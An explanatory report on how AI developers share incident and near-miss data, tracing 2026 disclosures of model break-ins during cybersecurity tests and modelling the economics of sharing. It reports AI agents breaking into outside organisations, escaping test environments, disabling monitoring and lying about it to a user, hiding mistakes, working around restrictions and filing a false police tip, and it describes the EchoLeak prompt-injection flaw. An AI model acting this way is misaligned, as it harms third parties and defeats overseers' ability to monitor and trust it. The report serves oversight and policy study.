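# Voluntary sharing of AI incident and safety data among developers: incentives, trust and the risk of collapse

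## What AI developers share about failures, and with whom

AI developers hold most of the evidence about how their systems fail. They keep records of what a model read, wrote and did, they know how they trained it, and they can run it again to see whether it repeats a mistake. Other people learn of a failure when it visibly hurts someone or when the developer tells them. The law sometimes requires developers to disclose failures, but usually they decide for themselves whether to do so. Voluntary sharing ranges from private warnings between engineers at rival firms to posts on a company's website.

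Developers know much more about their models' failures than outsiders do, as an episode from July 2026 illustrates. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. By September, Anthropic had expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts, the written records of model sessions, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026). Nobody outside the company could have run that search. Businesses and governments that use the models also encounter failures, as Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, pointed out in remarks carried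 by The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, but they don't have the developer's records.

### Incidents, near misses and what people do about them

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a boundary that its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Usage varies, and Wei and Heim (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Their paper, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counts near misses as a type of incident, while the OECD uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

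Three activities follow from such events, and people often use their names interchangeably. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes between them. The Forum is an industry body for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

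| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Back and forth among many parties | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Joint learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
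| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and affected parties |

Suppose a model leaks customer data. The engineers who cut off its access and close the leak are doing incident response. The notice the company's lawyers send to a regulator is an incident report. If the company later tells other developers which weakness caused the leak, so they can check their own systems for it, that is information sharing. The table has no column for public disclosure, in which a developer itself publishes an account of a failure.

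The Forum argues that near misses should be handled through information sharing rather than mandatory reporting. Most fall below the threshold for a formal report, and a law that covered them all might discourage firms from volunteering early warnings. The Forum is funded and steered by the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in narrow mandates. Still, Wei and Heim reach a similar conclusion from a review of nine safety-critical industries in the United States. They found that reporting systems rarely try to serve both learning and accountability, because a firm that fears a fine will not volunteer its mistakes to the agency that imposes fines.

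### The material

Developers can share at least six kinds of information. The simplest is an account of an event: what happened, when, and what the company did about it. Others include vulnerabilities, which are flaws that somebody could exploit, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). Developers can also share threat indicators, which are traces of an attacker, such as accounts or traffic patterns. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* described the three companies exchanging information to detect customers who were using the outputs of American models to train imitations. The companies had an obvious commercial reason to cooperate in this case. Capability findings concern dangerous things a model turns out to be able to do, such as helping to design a biological weapon.

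The other two kinds, transcripts and safety datasets, are rawer. A transcript records the session itself, often including the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. Anthropic promised to release a redacted transcript of one of its July incidents, according to The Citizen's *Claude gains unauthorised 'real-world' access in AI hacking scandal*. A safety dataset collects attack prompts, test questions, transcripts of misbehaviour or similar items that others can use to test or protect their own models.

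Public accounts of an incident can leave out the records needed to find its cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would then give away private data without the user doing anything. Public advisories explain how the attack worked, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's own or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Those are different faults and presumably need different repairs. To tell them apart, an investigator would want the activity logs, the model's reasoning, and the documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the patch. The reasoning is imperfect evidence, since a model's written chain of thought does not always match what produced its answer. Such records may also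 be kept only for a limited time. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage rules.

### One near miss, four audiences

In an invented case, a developer is testing an unreleased agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, in a computing environment that should have no outside connection. The agent's task is to repair a broken program. It finds a password for a supplier's server in an old log file, reasons that the component the program is missing is probably on that server, and tries to log in. The environment does have an outside connection, so the request reaches the server, but the login fails because the password expired a week earlier. The supplier notices nothing. Two days later, a monitoring tool flags the transcript. Engineers repeat the task 200 times in a properly sealed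 environment, and the agent tries the password in 14 of those runs.

A competitor could make the most use of these details. If its engineers had the task, the location of the password and the agent's reasoning, they could try the same test on their own models within days and check their own environments for the same unintended connection. But sharing the details would also show the competitor how the developer designs its tests, how far along its unreleased model is, and that its containment failed.

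Alternatively, the developer could go to a shared body, an organisation that receives safety information from several firms, protects it and passes it on. Its staff could see whether other members had reported the same failure, which no single firm can see. One such proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations around the chipmaker Nvidia published in August 2026. It would take confidential reports of near misses as well as incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The developer would have to trust the staff with the full record. It could ask them to remove its name before passing anything on, though in a group of six firms the other five might well guess which one had reported.

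The developer could also report the event to government. On 16 October 2026 three American agencies issued voluntary guidance that covers almost exactly this case. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, and a "control near-miss" as an event that stopped short of that but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that if an attacker had planted the password along with an order to use it, the agencies would treat the action as instructed. Here nobody gave the agent such an order. Which label fits is debatable, because the login failed but the agent did get a request out of an environment meant to be sealed. A report would let officials learn of a weakness before it hurt anyone and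 ask other developers whether they had seen it too. But the developer would be giving evidence of poor containment to a state that may later investigate it or write rules for it, and in most places it would have no legal duty to do so.

The public would probably get the least detail, since the developer would cut whatever might help an attacker or a copycat. People would learn that an agent had tried a password it had no permission to use, and what the company had changed since. Even that could lead customers to ask questions and the supplier to consult its lawyers. A company can choose which competitor or agency to tell privately, but anyone can read a public post, and the company cannot take it back. The October guidance nevertheless calls for developers to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary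 SI incident practices*.

The developer may well tell none of them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that an agent that "probes a boundary and fails never gets published". "Never" is too strong. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), traced its summer incidents partly to two tendencies, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and said it had described both in earlier system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. But a general description of a tendency does not give another firm a particular event that it could try to reproduce.

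### Why public databases cannot fill the gap

Several public databases collect AI incidents. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans news coverage automatically and uses language models to classify it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. The OECD incident count may include duplicates, because the monitor groups articles within a four-day window and a story that returns to the news a month later can show up as a new event.

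Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and its entry in an incident database. Someone has to detect the event, recognise AI as the cause and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the report has to be collected for the database, and it has to fit the database's definition. In the invented example of the login attempt, the developer would detect the event, recognise AI as the cause and keep a record, but the record would not reach anyone who would report it.

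Several researchers say that dramatic events with an identifiable, English-speaking victim are more likely to be recorded than slow or diffuse harm. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of deceptive behaviour by deployed models, adds that news-based collections tend to miss technical incidents in which nobody dies, and that reports can take months to appear. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 recorded incidents with what companies told their investors, lists its data's dependence on media coverage as a limitation.

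The gap between recorded and estimated failures can be large, as it is for chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues examined how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The researchers estimated that there were roughly 2.4 million such failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They based this on figures OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, including that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

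The two sources also suggest different trends in risk. Database entries rose sixfold, which suggests that the technology is getting more dangerous. But the estimate suggests that conversations in which people sought this kind of help tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60 percent to about a third. That conclusion is shaky because it assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and because the researchers' own model gives only about 59 percent weight to the reading that use is growing while harm per conversation declines. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figures for Gemini, the second most used chatbot, so the estimate for the whole industry relies on numbers that one company chose to publish.

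The databases are still useful because they give a minimum for the true number of incidents and include harm that happens offline, which developers' logs do not record. But they are weak sources for learning how to prevent future failures. Wei and Heim add that they lack industry support, since most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

### How sharing began

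Outsiders were the first to collect reports of AI failures. A 2021 paper by Sean McGregor set out the idea of the AI Incident Database, which was meant to support learning from past failures as in aviation, and the OECD launched its monitor in 2023. On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, whose mandate included sharing knowledge about safety (Anthropic, *Frontier Model Forum*, 2023). They had also pledged at the White House to make it easier for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities in their systems (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum updates*, 2023). A working exchange took longer to set up. The Forum arranged some early briefings between firms, for example on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published, while experts and lawyers spent about a year settling what competitors could safely tell each other. In March 2025 the Forum announced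 that all member firms had signed an agreement to exchange vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, 2025). The agreement has no separate category for incidents or near misses. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum credited the first year of exchange with concrete safety improvements at member firms but did not specify any.

Until then, the members had mostly shared information about failures privately, or publicly when it suited them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a cybersecurity test. Within weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Google had admitted to break-ins by their own models, and the subject had reached heads of government. These events raise the question of whether voluntary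 sharing lasts once a failure becomes public.

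## What developers disclosed after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face made the first disclosure on 16 July 2026, announcing that an intruder had got into part of its production systems earlier that week. The company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not name the attacker, because the company did not know whose agents they were or which model powered them.

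OpenAI says it also did not know at first that its own models were behind the breach. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attacker had reached any OpenAI data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and on 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had left behind. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and issued a public statement on 21 July, explaining that the models had been looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills (OpenAI, 2026).

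The Wall Street Journal counted roughly ten days between the attack and OpenAI's confirmation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. If the chronology OpenAI published in August is right, the company was unaware of what its agents had done for nearly all of that time. It had missed several chances to find out sooner, which outsiders know about because OpenAI chose to publish them. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal server, and the tests resumed two days later.

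OpenAI had less choice about disclosing the breach itself. By 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their own evidence, so they could probably have identified OpenAI without its help. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing quickly, but Hugging Face had more or less forced it to.

On 20 July, OpenAI had also disclosed a separate incident, apparently without being forced to. An unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for computer code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI used the incident to explain why it now monitors a model's whole course of action as well as its individual steps. The company was already publishing some failures before anyone outside connected it with the Hugging Face breach, so it is hard to say how much of the later disclosure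 was due to the breach. Developers were also testing more persistent agents in 2026 than in 2025 and might have had more failures to report in any case.

### The demand for detail

Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that researchers and executives were publicly asking for more information within three days of OpenAI's first statement. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left for a rival, wanted a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, posted a list of 13 points to explore, and the security company Penligent listed eight aspects of the attack that OpenAI had not explained. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted the company to share far more so that others could learn from the case. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the investigation was still going on.

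On 28 July OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement, while Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem to which OpenAI had contributed. In the bullet points, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used other people's accounts on four more services, and that the "pre-release model" in its first statement was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Fortune (2026) described significant pressure on the company from across the industry to say more. On 26 August OpenAI published its full technical report. The same day, Redwood Research and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published their own investigation of how the models had behaved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

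The five-week wait was a problem for other developers, who needed to know whether their own tests had the same weaknesses. But an early account can be wrong, as the mistake about the pre-release model shows, and some of the most useful findings took weeks of work and were not available on 21 July. For example, OpenAI learned that none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Other developers can act on this finding by removing impossible tasks or giving their agents a way to give up.

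### Anthropic searches its records

Anthropic's disclosure has the clearest link to OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and by 24 July had found the three break-ins, the earliest from April. It tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July but reached only two, and it published on 30 July.

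Neither of those two had noticed anything and no journalist appears to have been asking, so the incidents might well have stayed secret if Anthropic had not disclosed them. Anthropic might not have found them itself if OpenAI had kept quiet, since OpenAI's admission seems to have made Anthropic curious about its own records.

Anthropic also benefited from disclosing second, because OpenAI had already disclosed something worse and Anthropic could present its own failure as the milder one. It praised OpenAI for publishing, urged other laboratories to do similar reviews, and then listed how its own incidents differed from OpenAI's. Most of the differences favoured Anthropic. For instance, it had found its incidents itself, and its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

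The next disclosure about Claude came on 4 August from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic later pointed out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Outside testers have their own records and reasons to publish, so a developer that lets them test its models gives up some control over what becomes public.

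Anthropic's first search also missed a case. SecurityWeek reported in September that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out a fourth break-in in January 2026. Anthropic found the relevant transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which it had asked to review the first three incidents. The late discovery is a reason for caution when any developer says it has found every incident.

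### Meta and Google speak when asked

All three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved tests run with a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic says that neither company knew the test machines were connected to the internet until Anthropic's review found this, and that it told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular says that it informed the relevant developers of the breaches in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Anthropic's finding most likely reached Meta and Google through Irregular within days.

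That would be an example of private sharing working fairly well, and the public learned of it only because a news story seven weeks later mentioned Irregular's role. Developers may send each other such warnings every week without the public knowing, so a count of public disclosures is a poor measure of how much they tell each other.

Meta confirmed its incident only after a press report. The Information, a technology news site, had cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company's systems during a test. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) dates that report to Thursday 6 August, but a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) cites Reuters and Guardian articles about the incident dated 5 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Reuters and the Guardian could hardly have followed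 up the story before it appeared. The letter refers to "Meta's disclosure", although the press report came first. A Meta spokesperson said that the model had behaved much like those in incidents already reported at other companies, and promised a full retrospective once Meta had the facts.

Google stayed silent for longer. On 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, it confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into the systems of three companies in May. A Google executive said that the model had stopped in all three cases and that Google had made sure the companies knew, and a spokesperson added that Google had notified authorities. If these statements are accurate, Google had met what many people would consider its main obligation, which was to tell the affected companies, but it had not told other developers or the public.

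These cases are the closest thing to a fair comparison in the sequence. Three developers learned at about the same time of similar break-ins during tests run by the same contractor. Anthropic published within a week of finding out, Meta confirmed its incident when a news site exposed it, and Google confirmed its own after about seven weeks, following a newspaper story. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had already been searching for such cases and Meta said it was still investigating. Still, if OpenAI's admission had created a general expectation that developers would come forward, it's odd that two large companies did so only after press reports.

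Little public information is available about other developers. The Indian Express includes Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, among those that reported similar incidents months after the event, but does not say what happened. In late September, Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as the companies that had disclosed incidents since July. xAI, Microsoft and Amazon were not on the list. Outsiders cannot tell whether these three companies had no such incidents, did not search for any, or found some and kept them private.

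### OpenAI writes rules for itself

On 4 September, nine days after OpenAI's long technical report, a team of outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The team rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not told the public. It promised that within weeks it would set rules for disclosing such cases.

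The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that Reuters found OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. They therefore probably knew when OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face breach, and many readers would have taken that account for a full confession. The wiki incident seems to have done less damage than the breach, but it hurt OpenAI's credibility in a way the breach had not, because the company had known about it and said nothing.

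The promised rules appeared on 16 September. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers misalignment, meaning behaviour by a model that departs from what its developers or users intended. Any employee may flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. As Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains, they assign each case to one of three tracks:

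| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Some technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving outside parties | None |

The deadlines apply to the cases that are easiest to publish. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach would have gone into the track for large investigations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), and the wiki incident might have gone there too, since it involved somebody else's website. There are decent reasons for delay, since a company shouldn't publish a weakness in another firm's systems before that firm has repaired it, and a rushed account can mislead. But reports on the events that matter most to outsiders can be delayed indefinitely,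 and OpenAI alone decides which events can wait.

OpenAI released six reports along with the framework. The cases included models hiding mistakes, writing instructions to themselves, and uploading files to the internet so that they could cite them. OpenAI said the cases came from the previous six months, but The Indian Express dates one to October 2025, eleven months before the release. OpenAI also warned that the reports describe individual cases and should not be read as evidence of how often its models misbehave. Other developers can check their own models for the same behavior, but six selected cases are not enough for an outsider to judge whether OpenAI's models are getting safer.

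An early test of the framework came in October. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reported that an OpenAI agent switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team on 3 October, and that another removed a monitoring system on 6 October and falsely told its user that it hadn't. OpenAI published both cases on 20 October. That is 12 business days even counting from the first event, so the company would have met its target for a minor investigation. When it published, OpenAI admitted that it didn't yet have "a satisfying explanation" for what had happened, Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*.

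OpenAI's admission that agents had interfered with the systems meant to catch them is the best evidence that the summer's events changed its habits. The admission was embarrassing, and there was no victim to complain. But OpenAI also had no other company's secrets to protect, no one to compensate and no government to placate. It is less clear whether OpenAI would disclose as quickly in a case with all three complications, and its record in September was not encouraging.

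### Governments among the victims

In the last week of September, much of the news about OpenAI's agents came from outside the company. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed on 24 September that the agents had broken into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had taken 84 days to notify Services Australia, which runs the portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*. It is unclear how much of that time passed before OpenAI knew of the breach, which matters a good deal in judging the company.

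The next day OpenAI said that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. It did not consider any of these cases breaches, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that apparent OpenAI agents had tried and failed to hack the US Department of Education's website, and OpenAI confirmed this. OpenAI also acknowledged 53 cases in which its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users online. After the July breach it had promised a much broader review of its models' past actions, which it now expected to take months.

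Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. The number comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, along with tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make their models misbehave. Most are not known to have caused any external harm. Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 5.5 model helps to explain how the total could be so large. In an experiment that made the task impossible to solve any other way, the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

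The figure means that the published incidents are a tiny, hand-picked share of what the companies are examining, but not that there were tens of thousands of cases like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the most severe the company had seen. Disclosures could rise because of more failures, more searching or more openness, and the published cases alone are not enough to distinguish between these causes.

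Anthropic's next report, on 9 October, included a case from 18 July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder to a website that collects information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The model had been inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. In a separate case, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Anthropic said most of the behaviour in the report was a form of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

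The police did not know about the false homicide tip because the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. It would almost certainly have gone unnoticed. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. It also notified the other government agencies involved. Of all the 2026 disclosures that concerned somebody outside the company, this one was the least prompted by a victim or a journalist. Anthropic's motives may not have been purely generous. By October, independent researchers had twice traced stray agents back to OpenAI, so a developer could no longer count on such traces staying hidden.

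### How long each step took

The table gives the dates that the companies, those affected and the press have made public.

| Developer and event | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication | What prompted publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: post to GitHub | No date given | No date given | No date given | 20 July | No known outside pressure |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July | The victim's announcement |
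| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (one not reached) | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta: one company | No date given | By late July | No date given | 5 August | The Information's report |
| OpenAI: German wiki | No date given | Weeks before publication | No date given | 4 September, by researchers | Researchers' report |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | August | No date given | 9 September | Preparation for METR's review |
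| OpenAI: six reports | October 2025 to August 2026 | No date given | No date given | 16 September | New framework, after the wiki incident |
| Google: three companies | May | By late July | No date given | 18 September | Wall Street Journal report |
| OpenAI: Services Australia | No date given | No date given | After 84 days | 24 September | Prime minister's announcement |
| OpenAI: US government websites | No date given | No date given | No date given | 25 September | Own review and Transluce's findings |
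| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Own discovery |
| OpenAI: disabled monitoring | 3 and 6 October | No date given | Nobody outside affected | 20 October | New framework |

In half of these cases, a victim, a reporter or an outside researcher either made the event public or was in a position to. OpenAI's more voluntary disclosures were mostly about events with no identified victim, while other people made the Hugging Face breach, the wiki case and the Australian breach public. Anthropic is the exception because it twice told organisations about intrusions or false submissions that they had not noticed.

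In the cases with complete dates, most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the incident. The false tip went undetected for 72 days, and Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police and two more to tell the public. The break-in from January went undetected for about seven months. Google was an exception, taking at least as long to confirm its incidents as some developers took to both detect and publish theirs. In general, though, better monitoring would have shortened the delay by months, compared with days for a publication deadline. OpenAI's targets of 6 and 12 business days apply only after someone has flagged a failure.

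The July breach encouraged disclosure by first prompting Anthropic to search its old transcripts, and what it then published came largely from that search. A company that wants to avoid embarrassment can choose not to search, without having to conceal anything. Outsiders would find that hard to distinguish from a clean record.

### What it cost them

The failures themselves caused some of the disruption to developers. OpenAI stopped all work on the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach and delayed other training. In September it paused training on its most capable models after an automatic shutdown mechanism failed to stop a misbehaving agent, which continued for another two and a half hours until engineers intervened. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training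 after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A responsible company would have had to take many of these steps even if it had told nobody about the failures.

A developer known to have had a failure can face demands for more information. Two days after Meta confirmed its incident, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a letter with 18 questions to answer by 7 September. She said she appreciated what Meta had shared, but asked for a time-stamped account of the incident, the complete transcripts and an explanation of any earlier incidents that Meta had not disclosed. Meta's statement to the press had been short, and each answer to the letter could have led to further questions.

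Customers may also have reacted. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Fortune that the incidents had eroded trust in the leading models and that security was becoming more important to companies choosing a supplier. This is one analyst's impression, and he was predicting lost business rather than measuring it.

The political response extended beyond the companies that had disclosed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September, and Altman and Musk backed the idea. President Donald Trump, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were among those who argued against new regulation. After the revelations about US government websites, Representative Josh Gottheimer wanted Congress to return early and pass legislation on rogue AI. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026),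 Anthropic's October report prompted the White House to impose a reporting mandate. A firm deciding whether to publish its next incident therefore has to consider that disclosure may bring new obligations for itself and its rivals.

The affected parties reacted differently. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models to strengthen its defences. Albanese complained to Altman personally that the company had taken "way too long" to inform Australia. The Philadelphia police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", even though it had caused them no known harm and Anthropic had volunteered the information. Hugging Face had suffered by far the worst attack of the three, but it heard from OpenAI on the day OpenAI made the connection. It is also a technology company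 with its own reasons to stay on good terms with a large developer. Three cases can't establish how much the prompt notice mattered, though the timing of notice is one of the few things a developer can still control after the harm has happened.

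## What a developer gains and loses by sharing with competitors

A developer that tells only its competitors about a failure avoids most of the public reaction, but it gives the details to the companies best placed to use them against it. It may still share because it wants their warnings in return. *Shall we collaborate?* (2016), a study of organisations that exchange security information, treats the information a firm receives as its main incentive to share. For example, if Anthropic had noticed its model's April 2026 break-in when it happened and warned its competitors, Google might have checked its own tests before Gemini did much the same in May.

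A developer also gains when its rivals avoid failures, because a failure at one company can bring new rules for all of them. Sharing may improve the developer's standing with customers and with regulators, who have reason to go easier on a firm that warned others early. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, point out that a firm that reports a breach to a central body signals that it takes security seriously.

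Sharing takes staff time, because engineers have to write up the failure and lawyers have to decide what the developer can send. The information may also leak. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two cases involving CERT, a reporting centre for security flaws sponsored by the US government. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, claiming that CERT had passed details of vulnerabilities to third parties, including potential competitors. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the specifics to a public mailing list.

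A leaked account of a firm's own mistake can become evidence in a lawsuit and frighten investors. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, cite two studies that found that companies lost market value after announcing security breaches. Even without a leak, sharing helps rivals. Naghizadeh and Liu note that a firm may prefer to keep a good defence to itself, because a competitor that suffers a successful attack could lose customers to it.

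A developer receives most of the gains whether or not it shares anything, but it incurs the losses only if it shares. In a group of six, a firm that receives five warnings learns just as much from them if it never sends one. It also benefits when other firms' candour helps to create a calmer regulatory climate. Using what others share while sharing little oneself is called free riding. Only the gains to a firm's reputation with regulators and customers depend directly on what it contributes.

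### Does a warning replace a firm's own work?

Economists began to model this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to form information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), in which firms in one industry exchange security warnings. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) model two firms that each choose how much to spend on security to minimise the sum of that spending and their expected loss from a breach. Each firm also shares some fraction of its security knowledge, which lowers the other's chance of a breach. Gordon and colleagues deliberately leave out rivalry, so neither firm gains customers when the other suffers a breach. They also include no direct cost of sharing.

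In the simplest case, a dollar of a partner's spending, once shared, protects a firm as much as a dollar of its own. Suppose two firms would each spend 10 if alone, and each shares half of what it learns with the other. Both then cut their spending to about 6.67. Each receives the equivalent of 3.33 from the other, so it has the same protection as before at two thirds of the cost.

Under more general assumptions, security can go up or down. In one numerical example, a firm that receives shared information cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm still benefits because it saves more than it expects to lose from the higher risk. This result is less reassuring for AI, where other people may bear much of the loss. When an agent breaks into a hospital's systems, the hospital suffers too, and a developer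 that counts only its own losses will cut its spending too far. Gordon and colleagues exclude such effects on outsiders from their welfare calculation.

The discussion so far has assumed that someone enforces sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if each firm can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is no sharing. When firm A shares more, firm B needs to spend less on its own security. B then has less knowledge to pass back, which leaves A worse off. Strictly speaking, a firm whose partner shares nothing has no reason to prefer either choice, because sharing costs nothing in the model, but even a small cost, such as an hour of a lawyer's time, would give it a reason not to share.

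One proposal is to charge each of two member firms for the other's actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy, so that each has a reason to prevent breaches at both. The body running the exchange would need to verify those losses and know how security spending affects each firm's risk. It's hard to imagine six AI developers agreeing on either the losses or the effect of spending.

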